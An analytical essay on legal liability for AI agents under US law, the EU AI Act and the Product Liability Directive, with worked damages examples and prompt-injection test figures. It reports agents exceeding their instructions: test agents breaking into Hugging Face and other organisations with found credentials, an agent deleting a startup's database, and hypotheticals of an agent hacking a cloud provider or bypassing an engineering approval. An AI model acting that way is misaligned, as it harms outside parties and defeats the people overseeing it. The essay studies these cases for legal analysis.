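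The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in. They say OpenAI worked out that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. He alleges that they endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about safety. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed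 only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and return any money or property it obtained improperly. None of this would pay Hugging Face's clean-up costs.

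An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair defense of OpenAI, but it could hurt the industry in later cases, because if every lab knows that its agents may exceed their instructions, none can easily call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

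The breach reveals less about thin agent products. OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment, set the task and ran the agents. Because it was model provider, vendor and user at once, no court will have to decide in this case whether Anysphere's permissions or a customer's stray token matters more than the model. The state attorneys general noted that OpenAI had run the test without the filters it uses in released products to stop high-risk hacking. The agents' conduct is therefore poor evidence of how the same models would behave inside a commercial coding tool.

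The lawsuit could still produce evidence for claims against model providers. Internal records might show how often OpenAI's models exceeded their instructions, what reduced the problem and what the company told its business customers. A vendor's injured customer could use them to argue that a safer model was feasible, or that the provider should have warned vendors about a danger it knew about. The allegations remain unproven.

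By 30 September, OpenAI faced another lawsuit over its agents' attacks. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that day that Anthropic had warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the caps and indemnities in its contracts as complete protection. The warning is not an admission that it would owe anything for an agent built on Claude, however, since companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from later complaints by investors.

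## What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives model providers legal duties that apply even if nobody proves that their models were defective. It also regulates the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them at work. The Act covers anyone who supplies a model or system in the EU, wherever they are based.

### Model providers, system providers and deployers

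The Act treats a model and a system as different things. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. An AI system is the working product, with an interface and usually some tools. Article 3 defines three roles that matter for agents:

- The provider of a general-purpose model develops it and supplies it under its own name.
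- The provider of an AI system does the same for the finished product.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

A wrapper vendor is the provider of an AI system. Anysphere is the provider of Cursor even when Cursor runs on Claude, but calling Claude over an API does not make Anysphere the provider of the model. If PocketOS were in the EU, it would be a deployer. Lena, who uses an agent to tidy her family photographs, has no duties under the Act because her use is private, but a freelancer who runs the same agent on a client's files is a deployer.

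| Set-up | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses Cursor with Claude | Anthropic | Anysphere | The company |
| A company uses Cursor with Composer | Anysphere, if Composer counts as general-purpose | Anysphere | The company |
| A freelancer uses Claude Code for a client | Anthropic | Anthropic | The freelancer |
| Lena uses a commercial agent at home | The company behind the model | The vendor | Nobody |
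| A hobbyist connects OpenClaw to Claude | Anthropic | The OpenClaw project, largely exempt | Nobody |

OpenClaw is largely exempt because the Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules (Article 2(12)).

A vendor can become a model provider by training the model further, which changes its weights. Writing a system prompt or adding tools changes only the system. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a vendor becomes a provider if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost millions of dollars, so the vendor of a thin agent product will almost never reach the threshold. A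 vendor that did reach it would have a provider's duties only for its modification.

### What the model provider owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations (Article 53). Providers of free, open models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

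The duty to inform vendors is vague. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a provider could report good performance across many tasks and add only general caveats, and that the Act gives vendors few ways to demand more. For example, Anthropic might tell Anysphere that Claude sometimes takes unintended actions, but not how often it uses access keys that nobody gave it. Anysphere would need that figure to decide whether its own code should block such keys.

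The most capable models have additional duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which probably includes most of the frontier models that run agents. Their providers must:

- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for models;
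- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

A systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, or matters such as public safety, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. One deleted database wouldn't qualify, but a flaw that let one malicious web page take over agents at thousands of companies might.

The incident duty could apply to smaller accidents, since the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. Whether a lost database counts as property is as unsettled here as in tort law. The provider must also be able to link the incident to its model, which Gardhouse and colleagues expect to be difficult when the model, the vendor's tools and the user's settings all contributed.

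### Agents in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how model providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

Under the Code, providers of systemic-risk models must always assess four dangers. Two of them, loss of control and offensive hacking, bear directly on agents. The others are harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must also test a model with the kinds of tools and surrounding software it is likely to have in use. For example, a provider might give the model a long job with access to a command line and watch whether it exceeds its instructions.

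The Code is less specific about what to do with the results. It mentions limiting what a system can do and making a model's reasoning easier to inspect, but providers choose the measures they consider appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues find nothing in it on emergency stops or on procedures for overseeing an agent. They also doubt that filters designed to catch a single harmful request will catch an agent that goes wrong gradually over a long task. The Code binds only model providers, so it doesn't specify which commands Anysphere should require approval for.

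### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

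According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, so a vendor that can't get proper documentation from its model provider can now complain to the Office.

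OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests about agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's into three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

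The Commission had not opened a formal investigation as of 6 December, but it was preparing to open one in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Any case must address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, which some lawyers think covers both incidents. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's "development". This dispute matters little for agents that customers already use, because those are on the market. But the first enforcement cases concern laboratories' own tests, so they may not clarify a model provider's duties when a vendor's product goes wrong.

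National authorities supervise most AI systems, including a Cursor agent that runs Claude. The AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the model, such as Claude Code. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

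### Why a coding agent is usually not high-risk

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. These are either products or safety components that certain EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, or systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas, which include education, employment, credit and the courts.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing software, sorting files or answering email. Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, not on the damage it could do. An agent with full control of a company's servers can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, while a simple program that ranks job applicants falls within them.

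The vendor of an ordinary agent still has some transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. For instance, if the agent chats with strangers on its user's behalf, the vendor must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These duties would not have protected PocketOS's database.

General-purpose assistants are more likely than coding tools to count as high-risk. In draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues discuss, the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses. The exclusion must appear consistently in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms won't help if the provider suggests elsewhere that people could use the product for hiring. Cursor's vendor can describe its product as a tool for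 programmers, but a vendor that advertises a desktop agent as able to do anything its user can do would have to be much more careful.

### Hiring, credit and Article 25

Suppose a recruitment agency in Lyon sets up a desktop agent to read applications, score candidates and email rejections. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Narrow tasks that don't materially influence a decision, such as renaming applicants' files, are exempt. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so an agent that scores candidates would normally be high-risk.

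If the vendor sold the agent for recruitment, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. It must document the system, manage its risks, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The agency, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. A bank that used a high-risk system to evaluate borrowers would also have to assess the effect on their fundamental rights before using it. Uuk notes that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

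If the vendor sold the agent for general office work and excluded recruitment, the provider's duties would shift from the vendor to the agency in Lyon. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. It is less clear whether a manager who once asks the agent to compare two CVs has changed its purpose. The case is much stronger if the agency regularly uses the agent to score every applicant.

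Article 25(2), as amended this year, normally requires the original vendor to help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

If a vendor's ban on high-risk uses is consistent enough, it therefore keeps the vendor's product out of the high-risk category and removes the vendor's duty to help a customer who ignores the ban. The agency would be left with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them. It would be more sensible for the agency to buy a product that the vendor sells for recruitment.

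The result is reasonable where the customer knowingly broke a clear rule. It is harsher on a small employer that never read the terms and saw the agent advertised for "any office task". Under the draft guidelines, however, such advertising could make the vendor the provider of a high-risk system.

### The new dates and the Cyber Resilience Act

These high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Until then, the agency in Lyon can use its agent without meeting them, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

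The Omnibus also connects the AI Act to the CRA. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. A high-risk system covered by the CRA is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA. The vendor of a recruitment agent that runs on customers' computers can therefore do most of its security work once for both laws, but it must still show separately that the agent is accurate and robust.

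A vendor whose agent runs only on its own servers and falls outside the CRA can't rely on this connection and has to meet Article 15 directly. For an ordinary coding agent, Article 15 doesn't apply, and the security duties come mainly from the CRA.

### How well the division of duties suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think that dividing responsibility among clearly separate roles might work for many conventional AI systems but can easily fail with agents. They conclude that it is inadequate when several agents interact, because no single company can gather the information needed to oversee them all. They see an advantage in giving the model provider some duties, since some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to reduce once in the model than separately in every product. They also think the Code's combination of testing, outside review and repeated reassessment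 suits agents fairly well, because new behaviour can appear after release.

No model provider can foresee every combination of tools, permissions and surroundings, so some of the risk has to be managed after the agent is installed. The deployer controls many of those conditions but has the lightest duties. The provider of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight and tell the deployer how to carry that out, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that even then the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put complex oversight measures in place.

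Companies that make the tools an agent uses may have no role under the Act. Railway, whose API carried out the PocketOS deletion, was not the provider of the model or the agent. The Act mostly leaves the obligations of such suppliers to private contracts, which it requires only when the system is high-risk.

Poor information makes the problem worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an agent's user may not learn of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it, or it may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. The last reason fits PocketOS best. The token was harmless in its file until an agent that could search files and send requests found it, so documentation about Claude alone would not have revealed the danger.

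Gardhouse and colleagues mostly examine high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model, where the Act's duties are heaviest. The gaps they find are wider for a coding agent, whose vendor and business users have very few duties under the Act.

### Fines without a right to damages

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to sue for compensation. It only lets them complain to an authority, which may fine the company. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

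A breach can still help someone who sues under another law. If a rejected candidate sues the agency in Lyon for discrimination, missing logs or the lack of any human oversight could be useful evidence. A breach can also trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective, if the broken rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

That presumption would rarely help Lena. The high-risk rules don't cover an ordinary desktop agent, and they protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A rule about fair hiring, for example, wasn't meant to prevent the loss of family photographs. A finding against the model provider might be more useful. If the Commission found that a provider had ignored test results showing that its model often exceeded its instructions, a business with a deleted database could cite this as evidence of carelessness. The business would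 still have to prove that the carelessness caused the deletion and that national law allows compensation for the loss.

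## Everyone pays a share: joint liability and the right to reclaim

A business that has lost a database can blame more than one company. By Crane's account, several things contributed to the PocketOS deletion: a token left in a file, a model that guessed, guardrails that didn't stop the command, and a cloud host that erased the data without asking for confirmation. The law could divide the loss among everyone whose choices helped cause it. It would then need a rule for the share of a party that can't pay.

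Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one party would make it answer for matters it neither knew about nor controlled. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt the model are often smaller and less expert. The user understands the task but may never hear about the model's known faults. Reed and colleagues would instead allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They are writing about regulation, and would keep the regulated user as the primary responsible party, but a court that divides damages weighs similar factors.

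### The Singapore working group

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies this thinking to private law. IMDA convened more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They made no policy recommendations and disagreed on several points. Most thought existing law, such as contract and negligence, could handle many cases, though victims would struggle to prove them.

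The group's general principle is that each party's responsibility should depend on its control, its access to information and its closeness to the end user. A model developer would deal with general risks, such as leaked data and hostile prompts, and a company that uses the model for a particular purpose would deal with the risks of that use. Some members wanted developers to do more because they have the most control over the model. Developers could also tell companies further down the chain about specific weaknesses, such as how often a model fails to ask for confirmation. The group worried that otherwise every company would warn that agents are unpredictable and leave the risk with the user.

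In the main hypothetical test case, Alice tells a personal assistant from Company Y to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. The hack causes Z more downtime, loses it money, and exposes other people's documents, which leads to identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

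A negligence claim by Z would face several difficulties:

- **Duty.** Y could foresee that a careless design might hurt someone, but its relationship with Z may be too distant for a duty of care. Otherwise Y might owe a duty to the whole world.
- **Breach.** The group would judge Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She gave a sensible instruction, and watching the agent constantly would be a heavy burden. The tool that clicked and typed for the agent worked correctly, although its maker could perhaps have blocked sites known to be harmful.
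- **Causation.** The written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such text is not a reliable record of why a model acted.
- **Remoteness.** Hacking is a surprising result of a class booking. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents do surprising things.

Harm is usually not too remote in law if the defendant could foresee its type, even if they couldn't foresee how it would happen. In the group's example, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial losses. By the same reasoning, a coding agent's vendor can foresee that data may be lost, even if it doesn't foresee that the agent will search for a stray token.

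IMDA also discusses a real case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. A Singapore court upheld the trades. It judged whether the seller had known of the mistake by what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach is harder to use for an agent, which may do something its programmer never considered. In another example, a company's agent had fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval step.

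The group accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. Z would then get nothing under negligence law, because there would be no fault for a court to divide. As an alternative, the group considered shared strict liability. Z could claim from any of a defined set of parties, such as the model developer, Y and the company deploying the agent, and they would settle their shares afterwards. The law could also name one of them to pay first, either because it has the money or because it is closest to the harm.

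Some members feared that this liability would have no clear limit, that users would become careless, and that careful companies would pay the same as careless ones. The companies could partly avoid the last problem by dividing the bill according to fault, so that careful ones pay less in the end. The group also considered narrower versions that would cap the amount, cover only high-risk or consumer uses, or cover only losses one or two steps from the agent's act.

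### How a court divides the loss

Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party, including the claimant, a percentage of the blame and reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole award from any liable party. A party that pays more than its share then has a right, called recourse, to recover the excess from the others.

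Suppose an agent causes a third party to lose $100,000. A court finds the user 20% at fault, the vendor 50% and the model provider 30%, but the vendor is insolvent and pays nothing.

| | Several-only liability | Joint liability, with the shortfall spread by fault |
|---|---|---|
| User pays | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Vendor pays | $0 | $0 |
| Model provider pays | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Victim collects | $50,000 | $100,000 |

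The vendor's missing $50,000 is split 20:30, which adds $20,000 to the user's share and $30,000 to the provider's. In practice, the victim would probably collect the full $100,000 from the provider, which would then claim $40,000 from the user. If the law doesn't spread the shortfall, the provider can reclaim only the user's original $20,000 and bears the other $80,000. If the user is a student with no savings, the provider bears the full $100,000 either way.

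PocketOS was the victim as well as the user, so with the same percentages, its 20% share of the fault would reduce its claim to $80,000. It would collect $30,000 from the provider under several-only liability and $80,000 under joint liability. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law for US states, would make a careless claimant share the shortfall too, so PocketOS would collect $60,000.

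Joint liability protects a blameless victim from a vendor's bankruptcy, but it can make a company that was 5% at fault pay for everyone. Several-only liability avoids that by leaving the bankrupt party's share with the victim. American states have chosen differently, and the American Law Institute found no majority rule when it summarised the subject in 2000:

- California keeps joint liability for economic losses but not for losses such as pain and suffering. The victim in the example could collect $100,000 from the model provider if California law allowed a claim for that kind of loss.
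- Texas imposes joint liability, with some exceptions, only on a defendant that is more than 50% responsible. Neither solvent party reaches that level, so the victim collects $50,000.
- Florida has largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases, with the same result.

States also treat careless claimants differently. California reduces the award, however large the claimant's share of the fault. Texas and Florida generally give nothing to a claimant who is more than 50% at fault. In Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Alabama, even slight carelessness can defeat a negligence claim. PocketOS could lose some or all of its damages because of its stray token, depending on the state.

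### The EU rule and its waiver for small companies

Under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them (Article 12(1)). The company that pays can seek reimbursement from the others under national law (Article 14). The PLD doesn't specify how to divide the compensation among them, so a French and a German court could split the same loss differently.

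A user isn't liable to the victim under the PLD, but may still have to pay. Suppose Lena carelessly approves a command and her defective agent deletes her flatmate's photographs from a shared drive. The flatmate can claim the full loss from the vendor, because Lena's carelessness doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the flatmate. If national law allows, the vendor can then recover part of what it paid from Lena.

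Under the PLD, a company that builds someone else's software into its product can waive by contract its right to reclaim compensation from the software's maker, provided the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market (Article 12(2)). That means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. The waiver is meant to support innovation by small software companies (Recital 54) and does not affect the victim's rights.

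The waiver helps a two-person company that sells a browser tool to a large agent vendor. If the tool is defective, a victim can still sue the small company, but the vendor can't recover from that company what it paid the victim. The waiver doesn't help a small vendor that builds a thin agent product on a large company's model, because that vendor is the one that needs recourse.

Joint liability also doesn't help when every liable company is bankrupt. In that case, Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to create any.

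### Four claimants on the PocketOS facts

The table applies American law, mainly California's, to everyone except the private user, who lives in the EU. That user and the outsider are hypothetical. The private user's agent has the same weaknesses as the one PocketOS used, but it reached the EU market after 8 December 2026 and deleted personal files.

| Claimant | Best defendant | Main obstacle | Likely result | Settled or uncertain |
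|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Anysphere, for any broken promise about guardrails | The liability cap and PocketOS's own mistakes | A small payment, unless it proves fraud or gross negligence | Mostly settled for the cap; uncertain for fraud and gross negligence |
| The car-rental firms | PocketOS, under their contracts | The terms of those contracts; against other companies, the economic loss rule | Perhaps a refund from PocketOS, and probably nothing from Anysphere or Anthropic | Mostly settled for negligence; uncertain for the contracts |
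| A private user in the EU | The vendor, under the PLD | Proving a defect, and the low financial value of personal files | The cost of restoring the files, with no contractual cap | Settled that software is a product; uncertain how safe an agent must be |
| An outsider whose system the agent enters | The business that set the agent to work | Proving carelessness, and a kind of loss the law recognises | Possibly its clean-up costs | Uncertain |

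Railway is a possible fourth defendant in the PocketOS case. Crane argued that his use of an agent was just what Railway had encouraged, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. IMDA's working group considered whether a company should guard its systems against agents that it knows about or wants as users. Railway both knew about agents and wanted them as users, which strengthens the case for giving it a share of the liability.

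PocketOS would need to decide early whether to sue Railway. In many states, a defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to someone the claimant hasn't sued. If Anysphere persuaded a jury in a several-only state that Railway was 40% to blame, PocketOS would lose that 40% of its damages unless it had sued Railway too. Railway's contract might also limit what PocketOS could recover.

Crane wrote that some of the rental firms that use PocketOS "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". PocketOS could therefore foresee their losses, and it had contracts with them. Joint liability doesn't give the firms a claim against Anysphere or Anthropic, because it applies only to parties that are already liable. If the economic loss rule defeats the claims against both companies, neither owes the firms a share.

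**The private user.** This result holds only if the files are private. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also erased a year of lecture notes. A professor in the EU couldn't get compensation for those notes under the PLD because they were for work.

**The outsider.** Anthropic has disclosed a similar incident. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that an early model version Anthropic was testing came across a saved password and used it to gain administrator rights on an outside organisation's computers. It then changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The organisation might have claims against both Anthropic and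 the partner. If both were at fault and joint liability applied, it could collect from either without waiting for them to settle who was more to blame.

No court has yet ruled on such a claim arising from the Hugging Face break-in. California is suing OpenAI, and so is a public-interest law nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, but neither plaintiff is Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, reports that the agents stole login credentials and exploited further weaknesses to get in. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could argue that some of those weaknesses were Hugging Face's fault and should reduce the damages it could recover.

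### When the wrapper is free or comes from the model provider

If PocketOS had used OpenClaw with Claude, it would have had no paid vendor to sue. The best companies for it to sue would be Railway and perhaps Anthropic, whose business terms exclude compensation for lost data. The rental firms would still seek compensation from PocketOS. The private user in the EU would probably have no PLD claim against OpenClaw's volunteers, and would have to prove that the model itself was defective, unless a company had sold them a hosted version.

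An outsider may recover more if the agent came from volunteers who owe no duty of care than if it came from a vendor that is liable but bankrupt. In the $100,000 example, a court that found no duty would assign no fault to the volunteers. If it kept the user's and provider's blame in the ratio 20:30, the user would owe $40,000 and the provider $60,000, so the outsider would collect everything even in a several-only state. But the court might instead decide that the user was more to blame for choosing an agent with weak defaults.

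When the model provider also supplies the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, one company bears both the vendor's 50% and the provider's 30%, so it would pay $80,000 and the user $20,000. A large provider is less likely to be insolvent, and the victim no longer has to prove whether the model or the surrounding software failed. Under the PLD, the provider also can't escape liability by blaming another company's product design. A business customer such as PocketOS gains less, because the caps in the provider's contract still apply.

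### Blurred responsibility, extra lawsuits and capped recourse

Sharing the loss could lead each party to expect another to take precautions. A vendor might leave out a confirmation step because it expects the model to refuse, while the provider assumes the vendor will add one. Reed and colleagues use the term "accountability fragmentation" for a chain in which many companies contribute and none is clearly responsible for the result. Dividing damages by fault reduces this danger if courts first decide what each party should have done with what it controlled, but equal shares fixed in advance would make it worse.

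The cost of litigation is harder to avoid. After the victim wins, the companies may need a second round of expert evidence about training, system prompts and settings to divide the damages between them. For a loss of a few thousand dollars, that would cost more than the sum in dispute. If one party has to pay the victim first, the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle their shares, but the companies still have to argue over them. IMDA's working group also suggested record-keeping duties and simpler dispute procedures for consumers.

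A contract can limit how much a company reclaims, even when the fault is clear. Suppose the vendor in the example is solvent and pays the victim the full $100,000. Based on its share of the fault, the model provider owes the vendor $30,000. But if their contract caps claims at the past twelve months' fees, and the vendor spent $3,000 on model access in that time, it may recover only $3,000. If the provider paid the victim instead, it might use an indemnity from the vendor to try to reclaim all $100,000, including its own $30,000 share. That attempt could fail, because many American courts require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence.

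This objection matters more for fairness between companies than for the victim, who can collect under joint liability even if the company that pays can't reclaim anything. Article 15 of the EU's PLD only stops contracts from limiting liability to the injured person, so a cap between vendor and provider is probably still valid unless national law forbids it. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses, which might help a small vendor there. Elsewhere, a small vendor could owe the victim the whole loss and recover almost nothing from the much larger company whose model helped to cause it.

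## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Whether it is fair for a small vendor to bear most of a loss depends partly on whether the vendor or the model provider could have prevented it for less. The American law professor Guido Calabresi made this comparison central to accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so a loss should fall on the party who could have avoided it at least cost, even if someone else made the worse mistake.

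Learned Hand's formula for negligence also compares a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent, but for one party at a time. In the PocketOS case, a court applying Hand's formula might find that Anysphere should have required someone to confirm the deletion first. A court applying Calabresi's test would also compare that precaution with what Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS could have done, and might put the loss on one of them instead.

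Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and each year ten of them lose data worth $20,000 on average. The total loss is $200,000.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Losses it could avert |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor keeps deleted files in a recovery folder for 30 days | $50,000 | $160,000, if it saves eight of the ten users |
| Every user reads every command, for ten hours a year at $50 an hour | $5 million | $200,000 at most |
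| Every user buys a separate backup for $60 | $600,000 | $200,000 at most |

On average, the vendor can avoid the loss most cheaply here, but users differ widely in how much their data is worth. At a risk of one in 1,000, a $60 backup is worth buying for anyone whose data is worth more than $60,000. If the vendor adds the recovery folder, the risk falls to one in 5,000 and the threshold rises to $300,000. Backups also protect against theft and broken disks, so they make sense for much less valuable data. The best result may therefore combine several parties' precautions, and how much each should spend depends on what the others have already done.

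A party also has to know about a risk to prevent it. Calabresi restated his test to account for this in a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff. Under the new version, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison.

### What the model provider can do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, for example by using an access key it found. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. An attacker may have hijacked it through prompt injection. The model may also be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic tests for but had not seen in practice when it published the article.

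Prompt injection has the most published figures. Many come from system cards, the reports that providers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The Decoder reported results for two Claude models in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took figures for coding agents from the Claude Fable 5 system card.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real life, such as fraud or leaked data. Trajectory Labs ran the agents with and without an automatic reviewer that checks each action.

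| Test | Model and set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Coding attacks that adapt to the model, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| | Three Claude models in Claude Code, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
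| | The same Claude models, with automatic review | 0% |

These figures measure how often planted text works once an attacker has placed it where the agent will read it, not the chance that an ordinary user will be attacked.

In the Trajectory Labs test, the choice of model mattered more than the reviewer. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, but the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without a reviewer. That supports giving model providers much of the responsibility for prompt injection. However, one of the two competitors paid for the test, and OpenAI had already updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Even zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, at which an attacker who emailed a million agents could expect about 4,000 successes.

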